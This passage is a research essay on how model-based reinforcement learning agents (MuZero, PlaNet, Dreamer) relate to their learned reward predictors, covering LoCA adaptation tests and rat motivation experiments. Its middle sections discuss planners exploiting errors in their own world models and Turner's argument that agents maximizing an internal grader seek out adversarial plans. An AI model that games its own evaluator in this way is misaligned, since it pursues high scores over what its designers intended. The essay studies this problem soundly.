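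The prior can strongly restrain MuZero's search, which scores each action by adding a bonus from the prior to the action's average return. Suppose a familiar move has a prior of 0.99 and an average return of 0.5 on the rescaled range from 0 to 1. An unfamiliar move has a prior of 0.01, and the model would wrongly predict a return of 1 for it, the maximum. Until the search tries that move, its return counts as 0, and its bonus is about 0.01 × 1.25 × √N after N simulations. At 50 simulations, the number MuZero uses in Atari, the unfamiliar move scores 0.09 and the familiar move scores 0.67. The search would need more than 1,500 simulations to try the unfamiliar move once, so with only 50 the overestimate has no effect on play.

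If we ranked situations by this agent's predicted reward, that unfamiliar outcome would come first, and we would wrongly expect the agent to pursue it. Two agents with identical reward predictors but different priors can behave differently when the search is short. This is a reason not to infer MuZero's ends from its predictor alone. The prior may not encode an end of its own, since we could equally describe it as determining which options the agent considers, just as people can overlook things they would like. But the prior learns from earlier searches, which depended on earlier predictions and values, so it also reflects what used to score well.

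### False values for states that cannot occur

An agent may pursue something worthless even if its reward predictor is right everywhere. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, studied Dyna-style agents, which update a value function on both real steps and steps from a learned model. They built a grid called BorderWorld, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering a goal square and 0 otherwise. The grid has a border of squares that the agent can never enter. Moving west reduces the agent's horizontal position by one almost everywhere, so a neural network tends to predict the same change next to the border, and the imagined agent steps into a border square.

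Real experience never updates the value of a square inside the wall, so initialization and generalization determine it. Suppose it starts at 1 and the discount is 0.9. A planning update then makes walking into the wall worth 0.9, while setting out for a goal ten steps away is worth 0.39, so the agent prefers the wall. Aminmansour and colleagues call this a hallucinated value, and they think rarely visited states can have the same problem. Their remedy runs the model backwards from states the agent has visited and updates the imagined earlier states towards the real later ones, so a false value never reaches a real state directly. In BorderWorld with an imperfect model, the variants that ran the model forwards failed, but theirs did not.

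The agent is drawn to the wall only because of a leftover number in its value function. Its reward predictor gives the wall 0, and no outcome behind the wall ever earned any reward. Correcting the leftover number would remove the attraction, so although an observer might conclude that the agent likes walls, this looks more like a false belief than an end.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Designers have also tried to make the restraint explicit, mostly for agents that learn from fixed recordings and therefore can't discover that a plan disappoints. MOPO, a method from 2020, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

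penalized reward = r̂(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

where u measures how uncertain the model is about that step and λ sets how much the uncertainty counts. In the earlier example, let u be the standard deviation of a plan's error and λ be 1. The familiar plans lose 0.1 and the unfamiliar ones lose 1, and the chance of picking an unfamiliar plan drops from about 62% to about 12%. MOReL, another method from 2020, sends the imagined agent to an absorbing state, one that it cannot leave, whenever it takes a highly uncertain step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) credits MOReL with strong guarantees on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one, but notes that the method never defines the exploitation it guards against.

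Dreamer 4 penalizes its policy for straying from recorded human play. This serves a similar purpose less directly, because the penalty keeps the policy near the data whether or not the model is uncertain.

A penalty also changes what the plans maximize. If we took the penalized score as the agent's standard, we would have to count certainty among its ends, along with reward. That seems wrong, since the designer added the penalty only because the predictor's scores are estimates. But in these methods the penalty comes from the designer. The agent doesn't doubt its scores, and it would maximize the raw score instead if someone set λ to zero.

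### What recent measurements and theory add

Two studies from 2026 looked for exploitation in working planners and found little. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans by following gradients through imagined rollouts. On a task where a two-jointed pendulum must swing upright, it compared predicted with actual returns across three training runs, with ten test episodes each, and found small differences. The paper suggests that planning over a short horizon and replanning at every step may explain this, and acknowledges that models of other environments might be less accurate.

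*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners, including one that uses gradients, because a planner using gradients might find flaws in a model that random sampling would miss. For each executed plan, it subtracted the return the agent received from the return the model predicted. The predicted return was too high for every planner, by an average of 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. The paper describes some optimism as expected, since its value function is deliberately weighted towards the better outcomes in the data. At 20 and 30 steps, the gap was largest for the planner that used only gradients, by a small margin, and it was no larger for a hybrid of gradients and sampling than for sampling alone.

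That is good evidence that gradients add little exploitation. It is weaker evidence about selection itself, because every planner in the comparison selects high-scoring plans. Testing randomly chosen plans would have shown how much of the excess of 2 was there before any search.

Constant optimism does no harm to choices, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its definition around this. It keeps the reward function fixed and compares two transition models, the true one T and the learned one T′. With J for the expected return of a policy, the pair is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

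J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

A reversal is a pair of policies for which the learned model predicts a higher return for the one that is really worse. The paper proves that the set of all stationary policies (those that don't change over time) contains a reversal unless the learned and true models rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. If a small change to a policy improves it in one model and worsens it in the other, the policies before and after the change form a reversal. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings must be identical. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't rule out reversals.

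This shows that reversals exist, not that a planner will find them or that they are large. For large ones the paper derives a safe horizon:

H = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on wrong next states, over all states and actions. If 1/(1 − γ) is at most H, the two models cannot rank any two policies in opposite orders with a gap of more than ε in each model. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11, which allows a discount of up to about 0.91. DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 corresponds to a horizon of 333, for which the guarantee requires δ below about one in 110,000. Hardly any learned model would have so small an error, and the theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, so in practice the guarantee is unavailable to long-horizon agents. Their actual reversals may still be small.

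### Turner's case against maximizing an evaluator

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in several 2022 posts, including *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, that the design itself leads agents to exploit such errors. An AI meant to make diamonds might have one part that proposes plans and another that grades them by how many diamonds they seem likely to produce, while the AI as a whole aims for high grades. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With four possible actions at each of twelve steps, there are almost 17 million. No grader will score all of them correctly, so some worthless plan will get a superb grade. An agent that aims for high grades is searching for that plan, so searching better makes the result worse. Turner concludes that such an agent cares about evaluations of diamonds rather than diamonds themselves.

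The grader in this argument is a function inside the agent that scores plans, like PlaNet's sum of predicted rewards. The argument doesn't require any interference with the reward signal.

How much Turner's argument proves depends on how the predictor's errors are distributed. If they are normally distributed, going from 1,000 plans to 17 million raises the expected overestimate only from 3.2 to about 5.4 standard deviations. The argument needs rare, enormous errors. Suppose one plan in 100,000 gets 100 extra points. A search of 1,000 random plans has about a 1% chance of including such a plan, while an exhaustive search of 17 million includes about 170 and is certain to choose one of them. Neural networks sometimes give absurd outputs for carefully chosen inputs, so errors like these are realistic for a strong enough search. The small gaps measured in 2026 come from short plans and modest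 searches, so they don't show whether stronger searches would produce large ones.

Several commenters objected. One argued that planning is too useful to give up, so researchers will have to learn how to plan safely unless someone can show that planning isn't effective or persuade everyone to avoid it. Turner answered that he objected to giving an agent the goal of high evaluations instead of the goal of diamonds, and had no objection to planning itself. An agent with the goal of diamonds uses its judgment to choose among a few plans. If it can reason about its own thinking, it will avoid lines of thought that are likely to fool it, since being fooled means fewer diamonds. Another commenter made the same point about search. An agent that predicts the results of using a planning method, as well as the results of carrying out a plan, would see that exhaustive search gives it a plan that fools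 its own grader, and would stop using it.

The critic also objected that this agent still searches among the plans it hasn't ruled out. Humans, the critic argued, reason the way Turner recommends and consider few plans, yet still talk themselves into cults and mad ideologies. Turner replied that in most of these cases other people had optimized the ideas to win converts. The critic answered that many crazy philosophies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner agreed that people sometimes fall for such ideas and raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, but he didn't think this mattered for his original point. The critic countered that an AI as capable as a whole society would presumably have to search about as much as a society does, and so might be just as likely to hit on dangerous thoughts.

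The objection I find hardest to answer for Turner is that a goal can go wrong in training just as a grader can.

An agent that has learned to want clear, sparkling stones would fill warehouses with quartz, a result as bad for someone who wanted diamonds as if the agent had fooled a grader. Turner accepts that an agent with bad values is dangerous. He claims only that it isn't searching for its own mistakes. Critics reply that the same is true of an agent that maximizes grades. When it finds a plan with a very high grade, they argue, it makes no mistake by its own standards, and the grade is an error only relative to what the designer intended.

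PlaNet scores a plan only by the sum of its predicted rewards, so it cannot detect when that sum is too high. Once trained, Dreamer's actor chooses actions without scoring them. The selection of overestimates happened earlier, whenever training made an action more likely because its imagined return was too high.

### A strange end or a false belief

Suppose an agent follows a plan with a predicted reward of 4 and receives 0. It may have been wrong about where the plan would lead, or it may have reached the state it was aiming for. To find out which, a researcher can start by feeding the frames the agent actually saw to the encoder and reading the reward head's output. If the output is about 0, the imagined states were wrong, and the agent expected a situation that never came about. An accurate reward head does not rule this out, as *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* shows.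 "False belief" is the natural description here, because the predictor and the environment both give the actual outcome a reward of about 0.

If the reward head still outputs 4 on the real frames, the agent got an outcome its predictor scores highly, and the only mismatch is with the environment's reward. This result is consistent with both descriptions.

A single odd choice never shows that an agent is mistaken about the world rather than odd in what it wants. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong transition model reverses the ranking of two policies, some other reward function, combined with the true transitions, reverses it too. For each state and action, this new reward is the number of discounted visits under the policy that is really worse minus the number under the better one.

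The converse fails when reward depends only on which of two buttons the agent presses, not on where the press leads. The policies then rank the same under every transition model, so a mistake about consequences can't explain why an agent prefers the button that gives no reward. The explanation must lie in the reward the agent is using, but this leaves open whether the agent is wrong about the reward or wants something else.

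Comparing an agent's choices under different reward heads can separate a false belief about the world from an attraction created by the reward head, which a single choice cannot do. The test keeps the world model and replaces the reward head with one that scores a different target. An agent that imagines walking through a wall to reach T1 will also imagine walking through it to reach T2, because the false belief carries over. An attraction that came from the first reward head would disappear with it. PlaNet allows this swap without retraining, while Dreamer's actor would have to train again in imagination.

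A different kind of evidence is how the agent treats a surprisingly good score. If plans really differ in worth with a standard deviation of τ, and the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the best estimate of a plan's worth keeps only a fraction of its lead over the average:

fraction kept = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When τ equals σ, a plan that scores 3 above average is probably worth about 1.5 above average. An agent that treated its scores as evidence would correct for this in some way, and might give up a little reward to test a plan whose score looked too high. PlaNet uses each sum uncorrected, whether it compared ten plans or 1,000. This is only weak evidence that the score is its end, because PlaNet cannot represent its own error and so could not have made the correction. MuZero's prior doesn't show that it treats its scores as uncertain, since the prior favors whatever earlier searches chose,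 even where the model is wrong. An agent would more clearly be treating its scores as evidence if it could represent its error and had learned from past overestimates, without a penalty from its designer, to discount high scores on unfamiliar plans.

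## Changing the reward and seeing what the agent does

Neuroscientists distinguish a habitual system, which repeats actions that were rewarded before, from a deliberative one, which considers what each action would lead to. The two behave differently when a reward changes. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for artificial agents called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA, based on experiments that tell the two systems apart in people and rodents. The junction in the earlier sections takes its rewards from this test.

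### One reward changes in one place

The environment has two targets, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. A zone with a one-way boundary surrounds T1, and an agent that enters it can't leave before the episode ends. Training has three phases, and nothing tells the agent when a new one begins:

1. The agent starts each episode anywhere and trains until it performs well. T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 a reward of 2.
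2. T1's reward drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode inside the zone, so it sees the new reward at T1 and nothing of the world outside.
3. The agent starts anywhere again, with T1 still at 1.

At intervals the researchers switch learning off and watch where the agent goes from starting points outside the zone.

An agent that plans from its reward predictor should choose T2 from almost everywhere by the end of phase 2. The layout and the reward at T2 haven't changed, so the agent only needs to correct its reward prediction for T1, and it can collect all the data for that in the zone. Once the predictor outputs 1 at T1, every plan that ends there scores at most 1, even from places the agent hasn't visited since the change. With a discount of 0.97, which van Seijen and colleagues used in a small grid world, T2 stays the better choice even if it is 22 steps further away than T1, because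 2 × 0.97²² is about 1.02. With a discount of 0.9, the margin would be only six steps, so the test needs a discount close to 1.

A model-free agent can't make this switch in phase 2. Its values for the squares outside the zone change only when it visits them, so it keeps setting out for T1.

### MuZero on Mountain Car

The original test scores an agent in phase 3 by how much extra training it needs before it reliably goes to T2:

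LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

Here fᵢ is the share of episodes in the i-th evaluation that end at T2 within a time limit, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An ideal planner scores 0. In the grid world, an agent that learned a table of transitions and rewards and planned thoroughly with it also scored 0. It did so even when the researchers slowed its learning tenfold, so the measure doesn't penalize slow learning in itself.

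Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, a task in which a cart with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom with the cart almost at rest. They compared MuZero with Sarsa(λ), a standard model-free method. The table gives regret in thousands of training steps.

| Method | Regret when trained on the changed task from scratch | LoCA regret |
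|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | 12.55 | 7.30 |
| MuZero, best setting | 15.21 | 2.24 |
| Ideal planner | | 0 |

MuZero learned the changed task from scratch more slowly than Sarsa(λ) but adapted to the change with less than a third of Sarsa(λ)'s regret. So it carries something useful from one reward to the next, but less than an ideal planner would. The result was sensitive to the amount of random exploration at the root of the search. Halving or doubling the best amount raised the regret by a factor of about two or more, and at three times that amount MuZero no longer found the right policy. Raising the number of simulations per move from 50 to 100 made little difference.

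PlaNet couldn't solve the task at all, probably because the targets were 80 to 120 steps away. Because it failed, the test couldn't measure how well PlaNet adapts.

### When the values lag behind the predictor

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They argued that almost any agent can relearn in phase 3, so the size of the regret is weak evidence about planning. Their version classifies an agent as adaptive or not by comparing its average return in phase 2 with that of the best policy. They draw no conclusion about an agent that never did well in phase 1.

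The first experiment compared three simple agents on the grid world, each with a learned model stored as a table. All three did about equally well in phase 1, but only one adapted in phase 2. It used a one-step model and, after every real step, updated the value of a randomly chosen state.

The second agent had the same one-step model but updated only the value of the state it was in. During phase 2 it was always in the zone, so the values outside it never changed. Wan and colleagues call this failure mode 1. The agent's predictor was right about T1, and its model was right about how to reach T2, yet in most evaluation episodes it moved back and forth without reaching either target. It did worse than Sarsa(λ), which went to T1 and collected the reward of 1.

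The outdated values probably explain the pacing. A square just outside the zone keeps roughly the value it had when T1 gave 4, while the squares inside have dropped to 1 or less. When the agent reaches the boundary, every step inside looks worse than staying out, so it turns back, and then the boundary looks best again. There was never any reward just outside the zone, and the agent's own reward predictor gives those squares 0, though an observer might conclude that the agent likes to stand there. If the predictor encodes the agent's ends, the agent is failing to pursue them, but if the value function does, then standing at the boundary is one of its ends, which makes sense only because being there used to be a means to reward.

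Wan and colleagues suspect that something similar happened to MuZero on Mountain Car. MuZero's value targets combine recorded rewards with a value that an earlier search saved alongside the experience. In phase 2 the agent makes no new searches outside the zone, so the saved values there are still based on T1 giving 4, and training keeps fitting the value function to them. An agent that recomputed the saved values with its current model would avoid this obstacle, although the correction would still have to spread back from T1.

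The third agent, which had a two-step model, failed differently. Given a state and an action, this model predicts where the agent will be two steps later, without being given the second action. It therefore learns to predict as if the agent will take its usual second action, which by the end of phase 1 is a step towards T1. If the agent considers stepping towards T2, the model predicts that it will then step back, so in effect the model contains hardly any route to T2. This is failure mode 2, in which the model's predictions depend on the policy the agent had when it collected the data. Van Seijen and colleagues had already measured this effect in a grid world, where one-step, two-step and five-step models had LoCA regrets of 1.68, 24.87 and 34.77 thousand.

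The two-step agent's behavior is poor evidence of its ends. Its reward predictor scores T2 highly, but the agent doesn't go there because its model represents T2 as nearly out of reach, even though the way there is open. The model makes this mistake because it mixes how the world works with how the agent usually behaves, and it has learned, in a sense correctly, that the agent never goes to T2.

### PlaNet, DreamerV2 and the stored past

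Wan and colleagues then tested agents that learn from images. In their Reacher task, a two-jointed arm must move its tip onto one of two targets in opposite corners and keep it there. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the agent gets the target's reward on every step it spends there. PlaNet and DreamerV2 train their world models on samples from a replay buffer, a large store of past experience. The researchers ran each agent once with the buffer left alone and once with it emptied at the start of each phase and refilled with 50 episodes of random actions. Neither agent adapted in either version.

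PlaNet's failure is more informative because PlaNet has no value function or stored policy that could be out of date. The researchers had also extended its search to 50 steps, and reaching a target takes about 25 actions on average. The fault therefore lies in the learned model or the search, and maps of predicted reward across the arm's positions suggested the model was at fault.

With the buffer left alone, DreamerV2's predictor still overestimated T1's reward at the end of phase 2, because old steps that recorded a reward of 4 remained in the buffer alongside new steps that recorded 1. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) later measured the same effect in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. With a large buffer, DreamerV2 predicted about 2.5 at T1. A predictor trained on squared error would predict exactly 2.5 if half the steps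 at T1 were old. Its prediction would fall below T2's reward of 2 only if new steps outnumbered old ones by more than two to one. Wan and colleagues trained DreamerV2 for a million steps in phase 1 and half a million in phase 2, so the new steps probably never reached that ratio. The agent kept going to the worse target even after much longer training in phase 3.

With the buffer emptied, the predictor was accurate for T1 and wrong everywhere else. A neural network's predictions all depend on shared weights, so training it only on the zone overwrote what it had learned outside, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A smaller buffer reduces interference from old data (failure mode 3) but worsens forgetting (failure mode 4).

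In the interference case, the agent that goes to T1 chooses correctly by its own predictor, since 2.5 is more than 2. A model-free agent with no predictor would make the same trip, and so would an agent that wanted T1 whatever reward it gave. We can tell only from the map of predicted rewards that this agent's standard is an average over two periods, one of which has ended, and that 2.5 was never an actual reward.

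The forgetting case is harder to describe in terms of ends. Nothing happened at T2, yet the predictor no longer predicts a reward of 2 there. If the agent's ends are whatever its predictor scores highly, it has lost an end because it spent a long time somewhere else. That can happen to people, but they usually lose interest gradually and for some reason, whereas here learning something else changed the network's weights. If the agent's end is the environment's reward, it has forgotten where some of the reward is. The second description is shorter, but both predict the same behavior.

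### Forgetting locally

Wan and colleagues built one adaptive agent with approximate values and rewards, but only by giving up neural networks. They modified linear Dyna, which computes predictions as weighted sums of many features. Each feature covers a small region, so learning in one place barely affects the rest. In a Mountain Car version of LoCA, the agent came close to the best possible return in phase 2, even when up to half of its actions had random effects. A version with neural networks failed, and with longer training its model eventually forgot T2's reward completely.

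Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the neural networks and changed which samples the buffer discards. When an ordinary buffer is full, it discards its oldest sample. Theirs, called LoFo, discards the oldest of the stored samples near the new one once there are too many of them. New samples from T1 therefore replace old samples from T1, and the samples from around T2 stay. To judge which states are near each other, the agent first moves at random and trains a network to give similar codes to states one action apart.

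PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of steps, so the researchers couldn't delete single steps. For each step they would have deleted, they kept the frame and blanked the reward. The agent can then still learn from old experience at T1 how the arm moves, but not what reward T1 gives. With this buffer, DreamerV2 predicted about 1 at T1, kept an accurate reward map elsewhere, and came close to the best possible return in phase 2. PlaNet adapted too. DreamerV2 also adapted in a harder version where the targets moved between episodes and T2 had its own color.

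The repair mostly changes which recorded rewards reach the predictor, and the trips to T1 stopped. This is good evidence that incorrect reward records had kept the original agents at T1. If some other part of the agent had treated T1 as an end in itself, correcting the records would not have been enough to stop the trips.

The researchers also tested a simpler agent in an 8-by-8 grid seen as an image. With the two largest ordinary buffers, the agent came close to the best return early in phase 2 and then got worse. At first, new steps at T1 far outnumbered the old ones while the buffer still held enough old experience from elsewhere, but that experience later ran out. An evaluation during the early peak would have classified the agent as adaptive, so a single success in a test like this is weak evidence without the later part of the curve.

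LoFo has been shown to work only where random movement explores most of the environment and only the rewards change. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that the Reacher targets are fairly close, and that longer tasks may also need better planning.

### One reward head for each region

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the reward predictor into separate heads on a shared world model. The agent explores at random, groups states with similar rewards, and gives each group its own head. In every run it formed three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. When a classifier detects a reward that doesn't fit, the agent identifies the group it belongs to, discards that group's old samples, freezes the rest of the world model and retrains only that head. The value function then learns from the predictions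 of all three heads.

Agents with separate heads adapted in every setting, and much faster than agents with LoFo. They kept this lead when Alver and colleagues made the test harder, first by adding noise to all the rewards and then also by making the zone around T1 slippery in phase 2. Agents with separate heads needed about as much memory and computing time as the ordinary agents, whereas the version with three complete models needed three times as much.

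The slippery zone is less challenging than it sounds. An agent that freezes everything except one reward head can't learn about the slipping, but this hardly affects whether it should enter the zone, because none of its actions would get it out. Grouping by reward also suits a test with three clear reward levels. If reward varied smoothly from place to place, it would not be obvious how to divide it among the heads.

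Changing one reward head, a small part of the agent, was enough to redirect it. Once the value function had adjusted to the new reward, the agent went to the other target, even though its latent states and its predictions of what its actions would do had not changed.

### Newer agents

A search found no LoCA study devoted to DreamerV3 or Dreamer 4, though Alver and colleagues cite DreamerV3 among the versions of Dreamer they mean to cover. The other recent evidence comes from looser tests. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), agents learned a maze with harmless lava that became harmful after 50,000 episodes. Dreamer fully regained its earlier performance, and faster than PPO, a model-free method that never did. But the agents could move around the whole maze after the change, so the experiment measured the kind of relearning that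 Wan and colleagues wanted to exclude.

*Adaptive World Models* (2024) changed the speed at which simulated bodies had to run to earn reward. An ordinary Dreamer agent struggled, while versions that also received an estimate of the current task adapted. A reward head without information about the current target speed can at best predict an average across speeds, much like the 2.5 at T1. The experiments also increased the weight of reward in the world model's loss to test whether too little weight explained the failure.

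*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a world-model agent adapted to changes in a real model car in about 10,000 steps, and to the move from simulation to the real car in about 40,000. The paper tested changes in dynamics and left changes in reward for later research. So the two best-known cases of newer agents adapting successfully involve obstacles and mechanics, and we know less about how these agents handle a changed reward.

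*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) concludes from the LoCA results that learning a model and searching it are not enough for an agent to correct outdated predictions while keeping those that still hold. It adds that LoCA tests only one local change of reward, in a world that resets after every episode. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that an agent would keep up with rewards that drift or change in several places.

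### Replacing the reward predictor

A researcher can also change the agent instead of the environment. With PlaNet, the researcher would run recorded frames through the frozen encoder, label the resulting latent states with a new reward, such as 0 at T1 and 3 at T2, and train a fresh reward head on those labels. The researcher would then put the new head into the agent and record where the agent goes before any further learning. PlaNet should change course at its next search. MuZero should do so only where its search overrides the old values and policy prior, and a Go-playing MuZero should not change course at all.

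Dreamer's actor has to be retrained before its behaviour reflects the new reward head. If the agent's old recordings are unchanged, ordinary training will pull that head back towards the environment's reward. DreamerV3's critic also learns partly from recorded rewards, so the actor would keep learning that T1 is worth going to. The researcher has to relabel the recordings with the new reward or stop training the reward head and critic on them. Otherwise the experiment will measure the combined effect of both rewards. MuZero has the same problem, because its value targets include ten recorded rewards.

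Alver and colleagues came close to running this test, but they retrained the reward head on the rewards the environment returned. Training it on arbitrary rewards instead would make its predictions differ from the environment's rewards. If the agent then went to T2 while T1 still gave a reward of 4, it would be following its predictor, but this wouldn't show whether it had a new end or a false belief about reward.

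Some agents are designed so that their reward can be changed. PETS, an older method that van Seijen and colleagues describe, learns how the world responds to actions but takes the reward function as given, so a user can swap in another. Plan2Explore, from 2020, first explores without a task and takes a reward once it has learned a model of the world. For most of its training, it has a detailed world model but no task reward that could be its end. It would be a mistake to infer its end from its world model at that stage, though its drive to explore is a fair candidate.

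Replacing the reward can also fail because the latent states lack information the new reward depends on. For example, a value-equivalent model may have merged red and blue targets, while the new reward depends on color. The agent would look indifferent to the new reward, or even seem to be pursuing the old one, when it can't distinguish the targets. Before drawing any conclusion about ends, a researcher should check that a simple decoder can distinguish the two targets using the latent state.

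Agents that reconstruct their observations, such as Dreamer, are less exposed to this problem. In 2022, Anand and colleagues trained MuZero's latent states to also predict observations. This helped a great deal on new levels of familiar games but less reliably on new tasks. So keeping more information about the world seems necessary for taking on a new reward, but it may not be sufficient.

### Rats that wanted salt before they had tasted it in need

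In LoCA, the agent visits T1 after the change, but rats in an experiment published by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge in 2013 responded correctly to a change in an outcome's value without experiencing that outcome again. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes the experiment in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). The rats had never been short of salt. In a test cage, a small stick came out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to avoid the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall.

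The experimenters then injected the rats with two chemicals that produce a feeling of severe salt deprivation. When the stick next appeared, without the spray, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes related experiments in which rats sought a bitter or sour taste that they had learned to associate with salt. Those rats had also never tasted salt while deprived of it.

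An agent with an ordinary reward predictor shouldn't be able to do this. Every recorded step with the stick ended in something unpleasant, so the predictor would give the stick a low score before and after the injection. Adding bodily state as an input wouldn't help much, because no recorded step comes from a salt-deprived state. The agent might reasonably assume that the new state makes no difference, or become less certain and explore, but the rats did neither. In an earlier post, which he has since marked as deprecated, Byrnes also argued that an agent couldn't do what the rats did if it learned about reward only by observing past rewards, as MuZero does, but could if it were able to query the true reward function about hypothetical situations.

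Byrnes doesn't think that rats have such access, since the real calculation involves pain receptors, hormones and several brain regions. In the 2024 post he proposes instead that one part of the brain learns from experience to predict bodily outcomes, such as salt in the mouth. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits that then evaluate whether a predicted outcome is good, given the body's present state. In his account, the injection changed this evaluation but not the prediction.

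The psychologist Frederick Toates had suggested in the 1980s that a learned cue interacts with the animal's present state in this way, as *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* explains. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives a reinforcement learning agent a drive that tracks how far the body is from its balance point. A simple version of the idea measures the drive as a distance and counts a reduction in it as reward:

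worth of salt = |balance − level now| − |balance − level after|

The value of a mouthful of salt water can change sign without any learning. Suppose the balance point is 10, a mouthful adds 2, and its value is how much it reduces the rat's distance from the balance point. For a rat at 10, the distance grows from 0 to 2, so the mouthful is worth −2. If the rat is at 6 instead, the distance shrinks from 4 to 2 and the same mouthful is worth +2.

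### Rats that had to find out

Other rats behaved much more like a LoCA agent that has not yet visited T1. In an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which Byrnes compares with the first, hungry rats learned that a lever gave sugar water and a chain gave food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both the lever and the chain. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had earlier drunk sugar water while thirsty, with no lever present, pressed the lever much more. The rats needed that experience to learn how rewarding sugar water is when they are thirsty.

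Byrnes proposes that predictions of bodily outcomes fade quickly with delay and distraction. The stick signaled that salt was seconds away, while a rat at the lever still had to walk to the dispenser and open a flap. One of Balleine's early results supports this. Rats that had learned to press a lever when hungry kept pressing it when they were full, following the food's old value, but they didn't open the flap to get the food. The smell of food at the flap might also explain the result, but later experiments designed to test distance also found that rats needed the extra experience more for distant outcomes than for immediate ones.

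The salt rats show that a learned prediction can be separate from the standard of value. Their learned part predicts salt, not reward, and contains nothing an experimenter could read as an end. Unlearned circuits determine whether salt is worth having, and they take the body's present state as an input. LeCun's proposed agent, which applies a hard-wired cost to learned predictions, has the same structure if the cost can depend on the agent's current condition. The lever-pressing rats show that this structure does not guarantee sensible behavior, because the prediction has to reach the part that evaluates it.

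In reply to Byrnes's earlier post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the claim that evolution gave the rats the goal of eating salt when they need it. He argued that evolution selected for reproductive success and produced rats that have no concept of it, but whose complicated machinery attaches value to situations they have never been in. This looks like a simple goal to people because they share much of that machinery. Byrnes answered that he was comparing the innate part of the brain with the part that learns during a lifetime, not evolution with the whole animal. Yudkowsky's objection is still a reason to be cautious about inferring a simple goal from the rats' behavior. For example, the formula above fits the stick and the salt water, but it gives the wrong answer for thirsty rats at the lever.

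An experimenter could run the same test on an artificial agent by making T1 give a reward of 4 when the agent's battery is full and 1 when it is low. The experimenter would train the agent only with a full battery, then drain the battery and skip phase 2. An agent that had learned T1's reward from experience would have no basis for switching to T2, but one that predicted what it would find at T1 and evaluated that with a fixed function of its charge could switch at once.

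## Deciding whether the predictor is a belief about reward or a desire

In the battery example, it is easy to tell which part of the agent represents the facts and which represents the ends. A reward predictor represents both with one number, so people can disagree about whether that number is a belief about reward or a desire.

### Two directions of fit

Many philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. When a belief does not match the world, the belief ought to change, whereas an unmet desire gives the person a reason to act. If a till receipt and a shopping list both include eggs but there are none in the bag, the receipt is wrong, while the list is fine and the shopper should go back for eggs. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, credits the idea to John Searle and explains that beliefs have conditions for being true, while desires have conditions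 for succeeding. Authors use the labels "mind-to-world" and "world-to-mind" in opposite ways, so describing the two directions is safer than naming them.

The reward predictor has the direction of fit of both a belief and a desire. When it outputs 4 for T1 and the environment returns 1, training changes the output, as new evidence should change a belief. When PlaNet compares plans, it chooses the one that ends at T1 because of that same 4, and the agent then moves until it reaches T1. The two roles are compatible because the belief is about how much reward T1 gives, and the desire is to be at T1.

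People have states a little like the predictor. Someone who believes that a restaurant is excellent will often go there, but we usually explain the visit with a second state, the desire for a good meal. Much of the dispute about the predictor is over whether explaining the agent's behavior also requires a second state.

### A belief about reward

Suppose the predictor is a belief about how much reward each situation gives, and the agent wants reward for its own sake. That one end then explains everything the agent does at the junction. It goes to T1 while T1 gives 4, keeps going there by mistake after the designer cuts the reward, and switches to T2 once it learns of the cut. If the predictor encoded the agent's ends instead, those ends would change slightly every time training adjusted a weight.

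The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in *Machine learning, functions and goals*, gives a reason to treat greater reward as the constant. He compares learning with natural selection. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function. Similarly, a learning system keeps the features that had the right effects and changes the others. In reinforcement learning, the right effects are those that bring more reward over a whole episode. One of his examples, the R-Max algorithm, keeps tables of predicted next states and predicted rewards, and searches a fixed number of steps ahead for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. The table entries change as it learns, but the changes generally help it get more reward. Butlin concludes that such systems have goals, and that we can judge their actions by whether they serve those goals.

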